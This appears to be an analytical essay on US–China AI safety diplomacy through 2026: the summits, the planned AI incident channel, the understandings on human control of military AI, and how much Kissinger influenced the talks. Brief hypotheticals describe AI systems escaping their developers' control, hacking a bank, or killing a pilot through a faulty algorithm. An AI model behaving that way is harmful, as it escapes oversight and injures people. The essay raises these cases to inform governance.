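The newsletter Geopolitechs asked in a headline whether Mythos was restarting the US–China dialogue on AI safety, and on 11 May, two days before Trump's visit to Beijing began, the Los Angeles Times reported that fears of an AI breakthrough were pushing the two countries to talk. The model probably helped put AI on the agenda, but it did not bring about the visit. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the summit followed months of expectations about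 deals on trade and technology.

The fear also helps explain why a Treasury secretary came to lead the American side, since his department is responsible for financial stability. But he was already dealing with He on trade and might have been given the subject anyway.

### Beijing, 13–15 May 2026

Trump's visit to China was the first by a US president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. The two governments also announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

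This was an agreement to talk, much like the one Biden and Xi had made at Woodside in 2023. Fudan University, in Shanghai, wrote that the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The specialists DigiChina consulted were less sure what the new channels would achieve. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, pointed out that four months later the two sides had signed nothing on AI guardrails, and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there.

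Relations were also worse than the ceremonies suggested. Before the summit, the State Department had imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). American officials would therefore be discussing AI safety with a government whose companies they believed were stealing the technology.

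### Bessent and He in New York, September 2026

By September the worry had grown beyond hacking. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (14 September 2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit.

Bessent and He met at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices the weekend before the summit to prepare for it. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent compared this to other cross-border activity and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

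These men were more senior than the officials who had met in Geneva in 2024. They were also negotiating about tariffs and investment, so they could bargain over several subjects at once. That made it easier to reach an agreement, but also easier for either government to hold up work on AI safety over a trade dispute.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. She presumably meant the New York meeting, which was the first of Trump's second term but not the first ever. The official texts issued after the summit set a date for the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted an earlier one.

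On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote publicly that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His Treasury secretary had just proposed a channel for reporting incidents, which was compatible with this position because it would not restrict what anyone may build.

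### Washington, 23–25 September 2026

The White House published the results late on the Friday the visit ended, and they included a modest formal AI agreement. Earlier that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had closed without one.

The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), provides for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026. It also provides for "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

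Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version, in which AI is the seventh of eight items. The wording is nearly the same as in the American version, which suggests that officials had agreed on it in advance, as they had with the nuclear sentence in Lima. But China called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese list also omits the term "super intelligence", which the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

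According to a separate Chinese readout of the leaders' conversation, which went further than the shared text, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks the last phrase echoes the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The phrase is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all AI, but vaguer because it doesn't identify a particular decision that had to remain under human control, as Lima did.

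The dialogue consists of talks, and the channel is a confidence-building measure. A third result, which Xinhua lists apart from the eight, is also a confidence-building measure. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wu found that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating.

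It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November does not mention it, and neither does the report of Bessent's interview the next day.

### How an incident channel would work

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The red telephone was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to install, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive.

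The two governments have not published a procedure for the AI channel, but an imaginary case can show what it is for. Suppose an AI system running on rented computers in Virginia breaks into a large Chinese bank. Beijing can trace the attack to the United States but cannot tell whether the American government ordered it, a criminal group rented the computers, or a company lost control of its own software. If Beijing assumes the American government ordered the attack, it may retaliate against American banks.

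With a channel, a Chinese office would send its American counterpart the time of the attack and the addresses of the computers used in it, and ask for an explanation. The American office would find the owner of the computers, have them disconnected and report what it had learned. Beijing could not verify a denial that any American agency was involved, but it could see whether the attack stopped, which would give it some reason to wait before retaliating.

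The channel could also carry warnings from Washington to Beijing. If an American company reported losing control of a model, the US government could alert China before the model did any damage there. This depends on the company reporting the problem, because most frontier models belong to private firms and the government may not otherwise learn of it.

Nobody has said publicly what would trigger a message. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what kind of notice each government would give. The trigger was easier to define for nuclear weapons. In a 1971 agreement that came out of the SALT talks, when Kissinger was national security adviser, Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A possible nuclear explosion is rare and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas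 criminals use AI to break into computers all the time. If every such case led to a message, officials would soon stop reading them, but if the threshold were very high, the first message might come too late.

The two governments may not agree on what counts as an incident. Lonergan observes that China worries about AI as a threat to the security of the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report a foreign model that spreads political material in China, but Washington would be unlikely to accept that as a security incident. Both governments are more likely to count an attack on a bank, the theft of a frontier model or the malfunction of a military system near the other country's forces, although the malfunction might instead fall under the planned military memorandum.

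A government would also have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting that a model has escaped control would mean admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what the model can do, which is the problem of secrecy that Kissinger and his co-authors described in 2019. A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate attack on runaway software. And the channel works only if the other side answers. China suspended high-level military contacts after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, just when the two armed forces most needed them.

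These measures do not limit weapons. The ABM Treaty of 1972 capped the number of interceptors each side could have, and satellites could show whether a country had built too many. The incident channel would leave both countries free to train any model and give it to their armed forces, so inspectors would have nothing to count. Lonergan concludes that the September measures are not arms control, because they do not restrain innovation or change the balance of power and have no means of verification or enforcement. She finds it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures. They may still be worth having, since both countries gain from avoiding an accident even if they continue to compete.

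### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, lasting about an hour, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power.

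The American accounts come from remarks by Trump and Bessent. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported Trump's statement that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes his call for "joint guardrails", which he did not describe. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

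| | American accounts | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks in general | Trump: the two leaders agreed that guardrails were good | Xi: the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks |
| The role of humans | Bessent: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
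| Military AI | Bessent: AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | Not mentioned |
| Status | Agreements between the two presidents | Xi's own remarks |

The last row matters most because Xinhua distinguished between what the two sides had agreed and what Xi had proposed. It reported one agreement from the meeting, to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and listed AI among Xi's proposals.

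In the interview, Bessent described the military understanding in three ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out a good deal of existing equipment, such as warship guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. The other two would allow such guns and apply only to larger operations, so they are probably closer to what he meant. But he did not explain what makes an operation "major", and a general who approves a plan has been "involved" even if software then selects every target.

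The understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, since nearly all military operations are non-nuclear, but its requirement is weaker, because it refers to involvement rather than control.

Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip. He had an incentive to do so, since Trump's three days in Asia had produced few tangible victories, in Reuters' judgment. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

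Xi may have accepted the point in private and preferred not to publish it. Or he may have made the general remark about human control that Xinhua reported, and the Americans took it as a commitment about weapons. The second explanation fits the precedent better, because in Lima, where officials had negotiated a text, Beijing published the sentence on nuclear weapons in the same words as Washington. Bessent's version is so far one government's report of a conversation. If both governments confirmed it, it would be a limit on how they use a weapon, and so a very informal kind of arms control.

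Later the same day the two presidents met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The declaration does not mention AI. It could naturally have repeated the Lima sentence on human control, but Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere.

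The nuclear talks were no further along. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February. China had less reason to accept limits, since it had a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000. The declaration is therefore a promise of dialogue, like the one on AI, and it has no timetable.

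Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce was due to run out on 10 January 2027.

### The argument over talking to Beijing

Supporters of the talks worry mainly about misunderstanding. Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before the first AI crisis, so that officials already know each other when it comes. Lonergan thinks both governments have reason to fear the effect of AI on nuclear decisions, and cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation. Sullivan on the Democratic side and Bessent on the Republican side both supported talks, as did Kissinger's co-authors. Bessent thinks the United States should compete with China while talking to it. In the November interview he argued that American laboratories had to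 keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that an understanding on military decisions was separate from that contest.

Opponents worry that Beijing wants talks as another place to ask for American technology, and that an administration eager for a successful summit may grant it to secure one. McGuire, the former White House official who favours tighter export controls, points to the Chinese complaints in Geneva about chips. Dodge and Hochberg object to any resulting treaty because they expect the United States to obey it and China to ignore it.

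The events of November are some evidence against the first of these fears. Washington tightened its chip controls the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. Chips may also be worth less in bargaining than either side of the debate assumes. Bessent told CNBC that China was placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, Beijing would give up little in return for permission to buy more. He had an interest in showing that the policy was working, but Stan's report in September that licensed chips were not selling is consistent with his account.

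The argument about theft is that China would learn more from technical talks than it gave away, an objection Kissinger raised in 2023. Kratsios's memorandum made it more pressing, but an official can accuse Chinese entities of theft and still support talks, and the administration he serves later agreed to them. The strength of the objection depends on what the officials discuss. A message that a bank is under attack reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. But if engineers from the two countries compared their methods for testing whether a model can design a weapon, they might well reveal something about how to build one that can. Washington could guard against this by starting with the incident channel and leaving technical exchanges until later, though it would learn less about Chinese models.

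Sceptics can also point to the talks' limited results. The Geneva meeting produced nothing that either government could name, and the May summit produced only an announcement. The two governments did better in September, when they published almost identical commitments, one of them with a date. But they have not said who would answer the incident channel, and the test of the dialogue is whether officials meet and agree on something more specific than further talks.

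## How much influence Kissinger had on the talks

The most direct evidence that Kissinger helped bring about the official talks is a tribute by Wang Jisi, the Chinese scholar who visited him in New York on 11 October 2023. Wang wrote it for Global Times after Kissinger's death, and Peking University reposted it. It is a good source for what Kissinger wanted that autumn, but much weaker on what he achieved.

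### Wang Jisi's account

Kissinger told Wang that he and Allison would soon publish an article with suggestions for the San Francisco summit. He also proposed that the two governments, and private institutions in both countries, hold talks and do joint research on AI to prevent risks, and he offered to coordinate the American side of the unofficial talks. Wang describes the agreement at Woodside a month later as progress that "should have included the hard work" of Kissinger and Allison.

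Wang heard the offer himself and had no obvious reason to invent it. Hu Ran, a doctoral student who was also in the room, published a note two days later, *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger* (Hu, 2023), which mentions US–China relations, the Middle East and "other issues", but not AI. The note is only a few sentences long, so it could easily have left out AI even if Kissinger discussed it. But Wang, unlike Hu, wrote after the Woodside summit, and the agreement may have made Kissinger's remarks on AI seem more important in retrospect.

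Wang's claim about Woodside reads as a supposition, since he writes "should have included" and names nobody who told him so. But Hu (2023), in *Prof. Wang Jisi Pays a Visit to Washington D.C. and New York*, reports that on the same trip Wang met Sarah Beran and Rush Doshi, who handled China at the National Security Council, and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. If one of them had told him that Kissinger helped to put AI on the agenda, Wang might have kept that confidential. As it stands, he knew that Kissinger had recommended talks and that the presidents later agreed to hold them, and he connected the two.

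According to the tribute, Kissinger also told Wang how moved he had been by his reception in Beijing in July. Wang reports the remarks on AI separately and does not say that Kissinger had raised the subject with Xi. This is only slight evidence that AI was not a large part of that meeting, because a tribute in a state-run newspaper would be unlikely to disclose what Xi had said in private.

Wang does not say whether anyone took up Kissinger's offer to coordinate. Kissinger died seven weeks after making it.

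### What officials have said

Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the American side of the talks as national security adviser, has discussed them at length since leaving office. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), the interviewer asked him about AI, unofficial dialogues and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but Kissinger's name appears only in Sullivan's current job title, Kissinger Professor at Harvard's Kennedy School.

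Sullivan came closer to Kissinger's language in a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He described talks with China on shared AI risks as "a modern version of arms control" and compared them to American dealings with the Soviet Union, though any official who knew Cold War history could have made that comparison without Kissinger's help. They disagreed about the larger relationship between the two countries. Kissinger wanted the presidents to begin by declaring their countries the greatest dangers to peace, while Sullivan was sceptical of any grand bargain and regarded competition as a "chronic condition" to be managed.

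Sullivan's failure to mention Kissinger is weak evidence, because nobody asked him where the idea of AI talks came from and officials tend to present policies as their own. Others may know more. Biden's aide Anne Neuberger heard Kissinger's plan at Washington National Cathedral in 2022, and Wang Yi discussed AI with him in Beijing, as Caixin Global reported. They or their colleagues may yet mention him in their memoirs.

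In a later article, Fu Ying, the former vice minister who shared a platform with Kissinger in 2019, presents China's AI dialogues with the United States, Britain and Singapore as achievements of Chinese diplomacy. She does so even though she had good reason to credit Kissinger and devotes much of the article to his book on AI. She writes that appeals for cooperation by Kissinger and others did not reflect the US government's actual position. She also suggests that Chinese leaders influenced Kissinger, since he often said that conversations with them had inspired his philosophical approach to questions such as AI. But he knew how to flatter his hosts and may have meant little by it.

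China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted more than 20 outcomes from Woodside and explained the AI dialogue as a response "to the expectations of the international community". That matches what the former White House official Julian Gewirtz recalled. Many governments were calling for action on AI that autumn, so Kissinger's article can have been only a small part of those expectations.

### The 33 days before Woodside

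*Foreign Affairs* published the article on 13 October 2023, 33 days before the summit. This timing is weak evidence that the article influenced the talks, because Kissinger told Wang that it was meant for the summit. He and Allison may also have known through their contacts that AI was likely to be on the agenda.

Several governments were preparing their own measures at the time:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
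|---|---|
| 13 October | *Foreign Affairs* publishes the article |
| 17 October | The US Commerce Department tightens its controls on AI chips |
| 18 October | Xi announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 26 October | The United Nations sets up an advisory body on AI |
| 30 October | Biden signs an executive order on AI safety |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
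| 15 November | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to hold talks on AI |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative five days after the article appeared, too soon for the article to have prompted it. In the initiative, China called for international cooperation on AI risks and objected to countries obstructing the AI development of others, a complaint about American chip controls. The UN body included both Chinese and American experts, according to CSIS's *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, an article on what the two countries could discuss. Kissinger and Allison described the British summit and the UN discussions as part of a conversation already under way.

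The Bletchley summit is more likely than the article to have influenced the Woodside agreement, if any recent public event did. Both governments sent officials to Bletchley and signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Their promise two weeks later to discuss such harm with each other was a small further step. Washington had also wanted Chinese commitments on military AI since early 2023, well before Kissinger and Allison published their article.

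Kissinger's earlier approaches to Americans and Chinese, between November 2022 and April 2023, are harder to rule out as an influence. The governments were still deciding what to discuss, so a suggestion from him could have made a difference. But there is no public record of anyone in either government acting on one.

### Drezner's argument that the trip would change nothing

In July 2023, Daniel Drezner argued in Politico Magazine that Kissinger's meeting with Xi would "not matter a whit" to US–China relations. His main reason was that American politics ruled out a return to the policies of Kissinger's day, which both Kissinger and Xi missed. Both parties had come to see China as a rival, and Republicans were attacking even Biden as too soft. The administration was also trying to restore contact without Kissinger's help, and had recently sent Secretary of State Blinken, Treasury Secretary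 Janet Yellen and the climate envoy, John Kerry, to Beijing.

Drezner expected Kissinger to exploit the trip with a prime-time television interview and "a high-profile magazine essay". *Foreign Affairs* published such an essay twelve weeks later. Kissinger died two weeks after the Woodside summit. Drezner then reprinted parts of his own piece, so the agreement on AI talks had evidently not changed his mind.

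American policy in the following months supports Drezner on the broad question. Four days after Kissinger and Allison called for cooperation on AI, the Commerce Department made it harder for China to buy the chips that AI requires. But Drezner was writing about the relationship as a whole and did not discuss AI. A promise to talk about AI risks did Biden little political harm at home and did not require him to relax the chip controls, so it could succeed in a political climate that ruled out anything larger. Officials were already seeking contact, as Drezner observed, so Kissinger was less necessary to the talks, but they also had reason to listen to him when he came home.

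### The article's proposals and what became of them

One sign of influence would be distinctive ideas from the article appearing in the agreements. The table compares the article's main proposals with what existed by December 2026.

| Proposal | What existed by December 2026 | Status | Credit to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extended private conversation between the two presidents on AI risks | Biden and Xi, and later Trump and Xi, discussed AI at summits. No public account shows that they covered the three topics in the article | Partly done | Wang credits the work of Kissinger and Allison, as an inference |
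| A joint advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, created by the presidents | Only unofficial dialogues and meetings of officials | Not done | None found |
| A US national commission of non-partisan former leaders | None known | Not done | None found |
| Mandatory tests for extreme risks before companies release a model | Biden's order of October 2023 made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies still test models, largely by choice | Partly done | None found |
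| Dialogue among scientists from countries that build large models | The UN advisory body and several unofficial dialogues brought such experts together | Partly done | None found |
| An international agency comparable to the IAEA | None | Not done | None found |

The proposals that came closest to being carried out were the least original. Companies were already testing their models when the article appeared, as Kissinger and Allison acknowledged, and Biden issued his order too soon afterwards for the article to have influenced it much. The proposal for a presidential advisory group was more original, but neither government created one.

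The Woodside agreement differs from the plan Kissinger and Allison published on 13 October. They wanted the presidents to talk first, scientists to advise them and formal negotiations to come last. Biden and Xi instead handed the subject to their officials. The outcome is closer to what Kissinger had proposed to Wang on 11 October, a dialogue between governments alongside one between private institutions. But a government dialogue was also the most obvious thing for Biden and Xi to agree on.

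The most concrete results of the later talks, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the channel for AI incidents, do not come from the article either. The channel partly resembles Kissinger's earlier idea of two groups of advisers with rapid access to each other, but its more obvious model is the Cold War hotline.

His advice may still have been good. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who once ran China policy at the White House, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the Biden administration's only official AI dialogue with China was "shambolic". Neither side had done the diplomatic groundwork, he says, so they arrived in Geneva with different expectations of the agenda. A group of scientists who had already met for several months might have discovered the disagreement before the officials did. Their meetings would not have resolved the dispute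 over chip controls, but the Americans would have known that the Chinese wanted to discuss little else.

The proposed agency has remained popular but is no closer to being created. R. David Edelman, a former White House official and Hass's guest on the podcast, heard a participant at a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026 call for "an IAEA for AI". Edelman thought a single agency was "a tall order", because international organisations might struggle even more than governments to keep up with AI. Several prominent people had suggested such an agency before Kissinger and Allison did, so even if it had been created, that would not have been clear evidence of their influence.

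### Track II dialogues that began without Kissinger

American and Chinese experts were already discussing military AI when Kissinger spoke at the Beijing forum in November 2019. A month earlier, Brookings and Fu's centre at Tsinghua University (CISS) had set up a dialogue on AI and international security. The centre's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of "US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence"* describes eight rounds of meetings and a working group on terminology. According to Fu, the participants worked on rules such as a ban on using AI weapons against nuclear power stations and large dams.

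Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, says governments might want such a dialogue because officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each problem. Outside experts can do that work, and a government can adopt the results or deny any connection with them. He says the participants have kept going because both countries have an interest in avoiding an unintended conflict, even though they do not trust each other.

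DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* shows in more detail how unofficial talks can affect official ones. The experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official session in Geneva. The Americans included a former senior official, who spoke anonymously, and Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. AI was first suggested as a topic for these talks around 2018.

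In one exercise, an imaginary country's weapon hits another country's aircraft and kills the pilot. Its government had not ordered the attack, and a faulty algorithm caused it. The participants quickly saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this explanation unless the two countries had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The former official said the exercise was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles.

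The group then discussed how to investigate accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so each would need some reason to believe that the other had found and fixed the fault before using the weapon again. By 2024 the Americans were trying to finish guidelines for testing military AI that dealt with this problem. They met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to report to them afterwards. This work is more detailed than anything Kissinger and Allison published on military AI.

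One participant in Thailand said that without Track II dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" the presidents agreed on at Woodside. The participant, who did not mention Kissinger, explained that officials must feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to a president, and that former officials can help by telling their old colleagues what they have learned, perhaps over a beer. The participant was anonymous and had as much reason to praise unofficial talks as Wang had to praise Kissinger but, unlike Wang, explained how the influence worked.

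Sullivan gives the claim modest support. He told The Wire China that Track II talks help each side understand the other's concerns and that this understanding "filters up" to the governments. He thought their usefulness for making progress on particular issues varied. He had not yet joined one on AI but intended to.

Credit cannot be divided neatly between Kissinger and these dialogues, because the same people were in contact with both. On his trip to the United States in October 2023, Wang met Kissinger, Hass, the editor of *Foreign Affairs* and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. An official who heard the case for AI talks that autumn could have heard it from any of a dozen people. The dialogues do show that the idea had persistent, well-connected advocates who did not depend on Kissinger.

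### Allison, Schmidt and Mundie after Kissinger's death

Graham Allison was soon back in Beijing, where he met Wang Yi alone on 26 March 2024 and joined a group of American business executives to meet Xi the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). Like Kissinger the year before, Allison said he was there in a personal capacity. Biden and Xi spoke by telephone a few days later, and Allison said he had nothing to do with the call.

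Allison's assistant said the main purpose of the meeting with Wang Yi was to discuss how to escape "Thucydides's Trap", Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The newspaper does not mention AI. Officials held their AI talks in Geneva seven weeks later, but the presidents had agreed to them the previous November. So there is no evidence that Allison pressed for AI talks while in Beijing, though he may have.

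In his essay for the Aspen Strategy Group that year, Allison argued against the sceptics and recommended the 2023 article, but he did not mention the official talks. He was better placed than almost anyone to say that the article had helped to start them, and Beijing's agreement to talk would have supported his argument. His silence suggests that he either did not believe the article had led to the talks or did not think they had achieved much.

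Eric Schmidt has done the most to keep Kissinger's concern with AI before the public, but he has put less emphasis on talks between Washington and Beijing. He and Allison discussed the US–China race at Harvard in November 2024. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) summarises the event. In March 2025, the Nixon Foundation quoted Schmidt as saying that before Kissinger took up the subject, "none of us were talking about" the effect of AI on governance, society and human identity. That may be true of his own circle, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a widely read book on the dangers of superintelligent machines in 2014, and governments had begun discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations the same year.

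In July 2025 Schmidt called for international cooperation to set boundaries for AI, according to *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025). That November, on the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, he published *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* in TIME. He described how models that reason, act on their own and circulate freely could together escape human control. He recalled that the nuclear powers had agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, and wrote that nothing equivalent existed for AI. This is an argument for nonproliferation, but he did not ask the United States and China to negotiate an agreement or revive their official talks, which had lapsed by then.

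The two men returned to Harvard on 2 December 2025. *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, a summary on a student-run site, reports that they asked when governments or multinational bodies should step in to prevent an AI arms race that threatened human existence. They encouraged students to study US–China relations and to design new institutions. Again, the summary includes no proposal for talks between the two governments.

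Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, took Kissinger's nuclear model furthest. He wrote *Genesis* (2024), Kissinger's last book, with Kissinger and Schmidt. *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a 2025 *New York Times* column that Friedman wrote with Mundie's help, argues that the two countries had to cooperate and sets out Mundie's plan for what Friedman openly calls an arms control regime. The two governments would prepare it in three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy, much as Washington and Moscow had once approached nuclear weapons.

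The plan centers on a "trust adjudicator", a program built into every AI system that would approve or block each action before the system carried it out. It would first check the action against the laws of the country concerned. Where no law applied, it would use widely shared moral ideas such as honesty and respect for life. Mundie and some colleagues had trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to see whether it could learn simple moral reasoning, and he thought the small experiment showed promise. Countries that refused to install the adjudicator would no longer be able to trade AI products with those that had it.

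Mundie pressed for US–China negotiations more explicitly than Schmidt did and took part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. He often had the impression that the Chinese worried more about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government. But his plan suits medical devices and household robots better than the military systems that troubled Kissinger. A government is unlikely to let a jointly designed program veto its weapons. Even if it agreed, it could secretly remove or alter the program, and the column does not explain how anyone would find out. The agreements that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 include neither the adjudicator nor the three working groups.
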